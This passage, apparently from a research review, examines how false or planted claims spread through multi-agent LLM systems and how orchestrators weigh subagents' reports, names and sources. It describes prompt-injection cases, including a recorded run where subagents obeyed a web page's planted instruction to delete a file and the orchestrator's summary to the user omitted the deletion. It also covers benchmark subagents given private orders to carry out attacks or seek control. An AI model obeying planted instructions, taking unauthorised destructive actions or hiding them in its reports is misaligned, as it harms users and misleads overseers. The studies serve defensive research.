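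False testimony misled the group even when the liar wasn't there to defend it. In a further test with GPT-5.5, the witness left before the discussion. When it left without testifying, the remaining four found the right answer in 93 of 120 stories, so they usually had enough evidence without it. When it gave false testimony before leaving, they found the right answer in only 37.

These rates probably overstate the danger in ordinary work, because the liar was always one of the two best-placed witnesses and the models did little or no reasoning before they answered. The evidence that a liar makes answers worse is still convincing, since all three models did far worse with one in the group.

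### When extra links help

The usual protection against one unreliable agent is to consult several, but the added links can also spread a false claim to more agents. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when a network can have enough links to be reliable without letting errors spread. They adapt models of infectious disease to calculate when errors would spread.

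Suppose each agent has its own source and exchanges reports with k neighbours. It takes a majority vote among all these signals, which are independent and equally reliable. Let k* be the smallest number of neighbours that makes the vote as accurate as the developer wants. Now suppose one agent believes a false claim. Before it corrects itself, it sends an average of τ exposures to the claim along each link, and each exposure convinces the recipient with probability q. It therefore misleads about qτk others. An error dies out if this number is below one and can grow if it is above one. A workable network needs

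k* ≤ k < 1/(qτ)

In the researchers' example, 32 agents have sources that are right 65% of the time. A majority vote needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy, and τ is 0.12:

| Chance that an exposure convinces | Links needed for reliability | Links at which errors can grow | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 16 | 50 | 16 to 31 |
| 1 in 3 | 16 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
| 2 in 3 | 16 | 12.5 | None |

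With gullible agents, no number of links meets both conditions. The result also depends on how much each agent communicates. If each agent divides a fixed amount of exposure among its neighbours, adding links makes each one weaker, and the number of links no longer affects whether a new error starts to grow.

The assumption that subagents are independent is doubtful. Adding subagents that all read the same post brings the extra risk but little of the extra reliability.

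A small experiment with grok-4.3 matched the arithmetic. Niu and colleagues planted one false report in groups of six agents. It misled an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. A third of the neighbours that received the report accepted it in each arrangement, so the extra links spread the error only by exposing more agents.

Each subagent usually reports to one parent, so an error on its way up to the orchestrator can survive or disappear at each hop, but it can't multiply. If each receiver accepts the error one time in three, it gets through three hops about 4% of the time. If each accepts it nine times in ten, it gets through 73% of the time. The error can spread once the orchestrator believes it and writes it into assignments for several new subagents. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) measured how an attacker's position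 affects its success in groups of six agents. After ten rounds, attacks succeeded 65% of the time when the attacker was at the hub of a star, 33% when every agent was connected to every other, and 24% when the attacker was at the edge of a star. A subagent's false report starts at the edge but reaches the hub if the orchestrator adopts it, so the orchestrator should check a subagent's claims before basing new assignments on them.

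### Does the receiver's own evidence make the difference?

These findings could differ because a receiver with its own evidence can correct an inherited judgement, while one without it passes the error on. Hsu and colleagues' models had the full background and moved back towards it. Most of Yan and colleagues' agents hadn't seen the last move, and many followed the liar. But the two studies also used different tasks, models and prompts, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

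Niu and colleagues gave receivers a false report with a stated reliability of 80% and varied the rating of each receiver's own source from 74% to 90%. Without exception across 420 decisions, receivers accepted the falsehood when their own source was rated 74% or 78%, said they were unsure at 80%, and kept the correct answer at 82% or above. However, the protocol gave them this rule, so the experiment shows only that a model can follow it when given the numbers. It doesn't show what a model does with an unlabelled summary.

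Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, studied groups in which no agent was trying to deceive the others. Three agents debated a question after one or more of them had read a false passage. With one misinformed agent, the debate did no better than a vote among three agents that hadn't talked to one another. On moral questions, it did 7 to 12 points worse. The other two agents usually won by outnumbering the misinformed one and seldom by changing its mind. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with the wrong answer finished with the right one.

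These results fit the distinction in one respect. The misinformed agent was no more persuasive than any other agent that disagreed, whereas Yan and colleagues' liar easily beat the honest witness. Becker and colleagues' agents could compare the false answer with what they had learned in training, but Yan and colleagues' agents could not have learned where the object was that way. Even when all three of Becker and colleagues' agents had read the falsehood, discussion beat a vote by up to 24 points, perhaps because the agents recalled some of what they had learned in training. Subagents checking a library version released after their training have no such knowledge to recall.

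The other half of the distinction has less support. Yan and colleagues added three observers who had seen none of the moves but could read the whole discussion. A majority of the observers chose the right answer in 32 runs, about the same as the participants' 31, but the observers agreed on the liar's answer in only 18 runs, compared with 51 for the participants. Seeing that two witnesses disagreed didn't help the observers recover the truth, but it often kept them from passing on the error. Subagent B could also have declined to pass on the error if the maintainer's reply had reached it, but it received only a single summary with nothing to contradict it.

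The distinction therefore seems right in a narrower form. To correct an error, a receiver must have, and use, evidence on the disputed point itself, and general information about the subject may not be enough. Without that evidence, it can still report a conflict and withhold judgement, but only if it receives both conflicting claims. Evidence about the library does not help against a planted instruction, because the receiver has to recognise that the text has no authority.

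Whether false content spreads depends partly on the prompt. Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable. When all three agents had read a false passage, the warning raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points, with no measurable loss when the passage was true. An extra agent that listed unsupported claims just before the vote never raised accuracy. Warning each subagent before it reads a page takes little effort and probably helps more than adding a reviewer after the agents have decided.

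### Setting the discount when content may be planted

An orchestrator should consider whether the model at each hop added evidence of its own or only retold the claim, just as it would when checking for honest mistakes. A long chain alone is not a reason to trust a claim more, on the assumption that manipulation fades along the way, or to suspect that the claim was planted.

A subagent that has its own evidence should report it separately from what it inherited. Suppose subagent B tests version 4.2 and finds no flaw, but after reading A's alarming summary it writes "version 4.2 may have a flaw". That statement mixes B's result with A's claim, so the orchestrator can't tell how much the post changed B's conclusion. It would be better for B to record a judgement from its own evidence before reading A's summary, then report both that judgement and A's. A large gap between the two would also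 be a warning sign, although the gap could be innocent if A had found real evidence that B lacked. This method requires an extra model call, and Hsu and colleagues measured such gaps but didn't test them as a defence.

When every model in a chain reads the same background, the final verdict already reflects it. An orchestrator that has also read the background counts it twice if it treats the verdict as independent evidence. Such an orchestrator should give the verdict weight only for information the subagents had that it lacks.

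The largest gap in the research is on attackers who adapt to the chain. Hsu and colleagues used a fixed set of comments. Paul and Nandy refined their texts against the agents' prompt rules but kept them fixed when testing the defences. An attacker who can see what reaches the end of a chain could keep the texts that survive and discard the rest. They might also tamper with the evidence that receivers use to correct one another, in which case re-anchoring would pull the chain towards the attacker's position.

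It is also unclear whether chains filter out false claims more than true ones. The groups in Yan and colleagues' study adopted a witness's lie more readily than the same witness's true account, but every agent could read the testimony directly. Zeng compared right and wrong names in a chain, but told the models to copy everything. To test chains that summarise and judge, researchers could give the first model either a true or a false warning about an invented library, in similar words, and count how often each reaches the end. Some receivers should be able to test the library, while others have only the summary. Attackers should then get several attempts to revise the false warning after seeing the chain's output. If true warnings still reached the end more often than false ones, an orchestrator would have reason to treat a claim's getting through the chain as evidence that it is true.

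## What do orchestrators trust today?

The effect of discounting a report depends on how much weight the orchestrator would otherwise give it. Suppose two subagents are equally reliable, and each one's report about version 4.2 should get a likelihood ratio of 6.1. If the orchestrator starts at 50% each time and goes to 95% after one report but 75% after the other, it is treating the ratios as 19 and 3. Halving both would give 9.5 and 1.5, so the first would still be more than six times the second. A developer therefore has to know what the model already responds to, which includes names.

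### Four subagents under changing labels

*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark that tests whether an orchestrator follows the evidence or the name a subagent displays. It has 1,890 tasks based on 30 scenarios, such as a web page with a planted instruction or a downloaded tool that deletes files. In each task, an orchestrator directs four subagents. One has private orders to ignore risks, carry out the attack or seek control of the work, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so any harm can only happen through a subagent it chose.

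The researchers tested a stronger and a cheaper orchestrator from each of four model families: GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, Kimi K3 and K2.6, GLM-5.2 and 4.7, and Minimax M3 and M2.5. All eight ran in the OpenCode harness, and some also ran in OpenClaw or Pi, for a total of 16 systems and 27,826 valid runs.

The labels came in seven versions. Three showed neutral letters, the true model names, or the model names with two swapped. The other four showed only whether each subagent was a "frontier" or an "efficient" model, or only whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own family, and this information was either true or reversed. Changing a label did not change the model behind it. Each task also required the orchestrator to consult at least one subagent, exactly two, or all four.

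Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored each run from 0 to 100 on eight kinds of failure: wrong responses from subagents, unsafe responses, authority that followed labels instead of evidence, missed risks, missing checks, failure to reconsider, harm to the final files, and lost usefulness. A ninth measure, the captured authority rate, is the share of runs in which the orchestrator adopted or acted on the risky response, counting only runs in which evidence contradicted it. DeepSeek agreed with human experts on whether this had happened in 92.7% of 96 sampled runs.

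### What false labels changed

In the eight OpenCode systems, the risky subagent had more influence when the labels were false:

| Share of tasks in which | Label | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | Family | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent got the first call | Tier | 12.3% | 33.9% |
| The risky subagent got the first call | Model | 21.9% | 33.5% |
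| The risky subagent received part of the work | Family | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| The risky subagent received part of the work | Model | 64.2% | 79.1% |
| The risky response governed what the system did | Family | 18.1% | 25.3% |
| The risky response governed what the system did | Tier | 14.6% | 18.5% |

The effect is large at the start of a task and much smaller by the time the system acts. The first row must also cover fewer tasks than the fourth, since an orchestrator can't give work to a subagent more often than it hears from one.

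The labels also probably did not cause the whole difference. Each scenario has 63 tasks, just enough to cover every combination of label, private order and consultation rule once, so each combination was tested with only one of four line-ups of models. Mao and colleagues print three pairs of runs to show the effect of a label, but the line-up also changed in all three. In two of the pairs, all four subagents in the false-label run had the same model and the same label, so the label gave the orchestrator no reason to prefer any of them. DeepSeek's input also included the labels when it rated who had authority, so they may have influenced its scores.

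On the direct measure of how much authority followed labels, the stronger orchestrators scored low, between 1.8 and 5.2 out of 100, while GLM-4.7 and Minimax M2.5 scored 17 to 26. The best evidence of family preference comes from the mixed line-ups, where the subagent that was actually from the orchestrator's family received a share of the tasks about 20 percentage points above an even split.

### Contradicted reports that still prevailed

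The captured authority rate averaged 72.0% across the 16 systems, ranging from 48.0% to 100%. It seems to describe a small part of the data, since Mao and colleagues list only 760 runs, about 3% of the total, in which authority persisted after a contradiction. The rate is also a poor guide to harm. Kimi K2.6 had a rate of 100% but left less harm than most of the other systems.

When the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, it had no reason to reconsider in 73.2% of tasks because no evidence contradicted any response. Consulting all four subagents lowered this share to 48.8%. When all four were consulted and one of them recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

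The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when a correction came before the first action, and in 56.5% when it came later. The harness also mattered because it determined which responses reached the orchestrator, so an orchestrator that seems too trusting may never have received the objection. A safer response was visible in 65.6% of OpenCode tasks but only 20.0% of OpenClaw tasks.

Small models may also trust a written report of success over what they can observe. *Claim Laundering* (2026) tested models that decide an agent's next step. For every model with up to four billion parameters, adding a claim of success to the record changed the decision more than changing the actual outcome did. One nine-billion-parameter model gave more weight to the outcome.

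### Three recorded failures

Mao and colleagues describe individual runs to illustrate each type of failure. These runs are useful for seeing what went wrong, but one run can't show how often a failure happens or that a label caused it.

**Trust in an apparent family member.** A user asked GLM-5.2 to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool. The model family labels were reversed, so subagent A, which ran GLM-4.7, was labelled an outsider, while B, C and D, the real outsiders, were labelled family. The orchestrator had A inspect the tool. A read a script that deletes every folder named "cache" and has a comment calling the cleanup "actually dangerous", but A did not raise an alarm. The orchestrator then had B, which ran GPT-5.6 Luna, carry out the cleanup, and C checked the result only afterwards. The paper attributes B's role to its family label. That is possible, but C and D had the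 same label, and the orchestrator never called D. It is also normal to have one subagent inspect a tool before another uses it.

**The orchestrator preferred a riskier check to a sufficient one.** GLM-5.2 had to produce an annotated copy of an old program. Subagent A wrote the file and checked its structure without running it, which was enough for a task that only added comments. Subagent B repeated that check and then ran the untrusted code, which turned out to be harmless. The orchestrator treated B's result as the better verification. Running a program usually does reveal more than reading it, but the orchestrator was wrong to ignore the risk.

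A user asked Minimax M3 for Python advice from a web page that also contained a planted instruction to delete a file. Subagent A fetched the page and deleted the file. Subagent B, the verifier, confirmed the page's headings and topics but carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator kept A's response as its main source and gave the user a summary that did not mention the missing file. Evidence in the run contradicted both subagents, but the published account describes no subagent warning the orchestrator about it.

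Labels can explain only the first of these failures. In the second, all four subagents ran the same model with the same label, and in the third the labels were hidden.

### Source names in web searches

Names can also determine which pages a subagent reports. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 4,822 requests to search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. Each search returned up to ten results, and the model chose which ones to show the user.

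A website may do well because its items are better or appear higher on the list. To rule out these explanations, the researchers compared items from different sites that met the same requirements, as judged by a model that could not see the sites' names. They also ran each list several times in rotated order, so that every item appeared in every position.

All 12 models preferred some sites and avoided others in each field, and they mostly agreed on which. For the four most common sites in each field, 110 of 144 pairs of model and site showed a clear preference. Preferred sites were a median of 15 percentage points above an average site, and avoided sites were a median of 18 below. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop.

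The agent often followed this preference even when it led to a worse match. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the agent chose only one. When the worse item came from a preferred site and the better one from an avoided site, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time at the median. The figure was 2% when the sites were reversed and 19% when both sites were neutral.

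To isolate the effect of a site's name, the researchers swapped the site names and addresses of two items and left the rest of the text unchanged. The same product was 19 to 65 percentage points more likely to be chosen under a preferred name, depending on the model. The effect was 3 to 24 points for hotels and 9 to 21 for papers.

They then tried three remedies on product choices where the text gave no price. The table shows how often five models chose the item from the preferred site, where 50% would mean no preference:

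| Model | No remedy | Same price added to both | Told that the site says nothing about price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

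Telling the models to ignore the site did almost nothing. Supplying the missing fact helped every model, though some only slightly. This remedy replaces one assumption with another that may be false, and the developer has to know in advance which shop the model avoids.

Training can create such preferences and remove them. Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop supplied the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop's product 70–75% of the time when both products were equally good. Training with an even split also reduced an existing preference for Amazon over three other shops from 54–63% to 50–52%.

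In the library example, subagent A might report a post from a familiar website and leave out the maintainer's reply on an obscure one. Correcting the orchestrator's own preferences would not help, because the orchestrator never sees the pages that A left out.

### When a name is evidence

A subagent's name is legitimate evidence if it helps predict which reports are right, beyond what the orchestrator can tell from their content. An orchestrator needs some kind of name to distinguish a subagent that is usually right about libraries from one that is often wrong.

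Swapping labels shows that a name influences a model's choice, but not that the influence is a mistake. When the names are true, relying on them might lead to better choices. Song and colleagues matched items only on the user's stated requirements, and a familiar shop may also have fewer fake listings or easier returns. Choosing an item that fails one of the stated requirements is harder to defend. In TrustFork, a model's brand was no guide to risk, because the researchers chose which subagent to make risky and gave it private orders. An attacker can likewise compromise a subagent of any brand.

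Models can learn how reliable a source is when they get feedback. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested how much models trusted reporters who were right 80% of the time. Two OpenAI models and Claude Sonnet refused to rely on most reporters in the first round, but after twelve rounds their trust was between 0.74 and 0.80. Claude Opus began with slightly more trust in a reporter described as Black (0.90) than in one described as white (0.82). In the last four rounds, when the models had a record of each reporter's accuracy, the difference was below 0.02 for every model.

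Without such feedback, models may rely on a source's popularity. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found in 670,000 trials that 13 models changed their beliefs more for a popular source than for a reliable one, although both effects were small. Repetition can also outweigh a source's credibility. *Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) summarises an earlier study in which models preferred institutions to individuals and social media until the less credible source's claim appeared several times.

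An orchestrator should usually treat agreement from a subagent in its own model family as weaker confirmation, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. An orchestrator that prefers its own family therefore gives more work to the subagents whose agreement is the weakest evidence.

### What hiding names costs

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, tested the simplest remedy on small open models. Groups of five agents answered questions, and each agent then read one other agent's answer and could revise its own. The prompt normally labeled which answer was the agent's own and which was a peer's, but the anonymous version left out these labels.

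The researchers divide an agent's tendency to switch answers into two parts: how much more it believes the other answer, and how much extra weight it gives to the label "peer" over "self". In groups of identical models, the labels don't indicate which answer is right, so the extra weight should be zero. It favoured the peer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. On medical questions, Qwen 32B adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

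In the same test, hiding the labels cut the rate at which the model gave up a right answer for a wrong one by 64.3%, but it also cut the rate at which the model corrected a wrong answer by 14.9%. If the model and its peer are identical, each should be right about as often when they disagree, so hiding the labels helps unless the model was originally more than 4.3 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to give up a right one. It almost certainly was not, given how often it switched overall. If the peer is a real expert, though, hiding its identity could do more harm than good.

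Mao and colleagues tried hiding names with Minimax M3 in all three harnesses, and 20 of 24 scores improved. The clearest gain was in missed risks, which fell by 6 to 9 points. But the score for how much authority followed labels barely changed, from 4.7 to 4.6 in OpenCode, and harm to the final files rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Hiding names seems to have made the orchestrator more careful in general, and it is not clear why.

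Proving that the names were genuine was worse, raising final harm in every harness by 0.2 to 6.5 points. A verified name rules out an impostor, but it can make the orchestrator trust a compromised subagent more. Systems that sign messages should therefore use the signature to decide whether to accept a message, but not present it to the orchestrator as a sign of quality.

A better design would probably hide the brand but keep the useful information a name carries. The software could give each subagent a lasting pseudonym with a record of its right and wrong reports. It could also show when two reports come from the same model family or the same page. For web pages, a subagent could first choose relevant passages without seeing the sites' names, then see the names only when judging reliability. Nobody seems to have tested this combination. Hiding a website's name throughout would be a mistake,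 because whether a claim comes from a maintainer or a stranger is some of the best evidence available.

### No measurement of path length

Two searches of recent preprints found no study that varies the number of hops a claim passes through and measures how much a model believes it. Mittal's formula for delegation chains calculates how reliable a chain should be, but doesn't measure how reliable a model thinks it is.

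Jhang's experiment comes closest. Models read a situation and a statement, then a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. For example, news of a water festival makes rain a less likely explanation for wet ground. The new sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and the models estimated the statement's probability before and after reading it.

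In 13 of 15 set-ups, a reported fact moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less than a stated one. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 25.3 points in the expected direction for a stated fact and 19.9 for a reported one, about a fifth less. From a 50% prior, one hop with an error rate of 11% would justify a reduction of that size. But the experiment doesn't define how far a model should move, so it can't show whether the reduction was too large or too small.

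GPT-6.1 Sol also moved in the wrong direction more often for reported facts (11.7% of the time) than for stated ones (9.2%), whereas a proper discount would only make the movement smaller. Reporting a sentence reduced its effect by 8.2 points if it made the statement less likely, but by only 2.6 points if it made the statement more likely. An orchestrator that discounted claims this way would underrate a relayed objection more than a relayed confirmation.

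"Someone said" adds one anonymous speaker, so the experiment can't show whether a model would believe a claim less after four hops than after one. Real reports often lack even that phrase. "Version 4.2 has a flaw" reads like a fact, and a model may give it full weight unless the software labels it as hearsay. Hsu and colleagues found that a verdict has much more influence when its reasons come with it, which suggests that wording may matter more than the number of hops.

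The test with invented libraries, described under the fourth view, could settle this without any training. Until someone runs it, a developer who adds a discount for each hop risks counting the same doubt twice if the model already distrusts hearsay. It would be safer to have the software calculate the probability from the original reports and give the orchestrator that figure, instead of asking it to discount the claims again.
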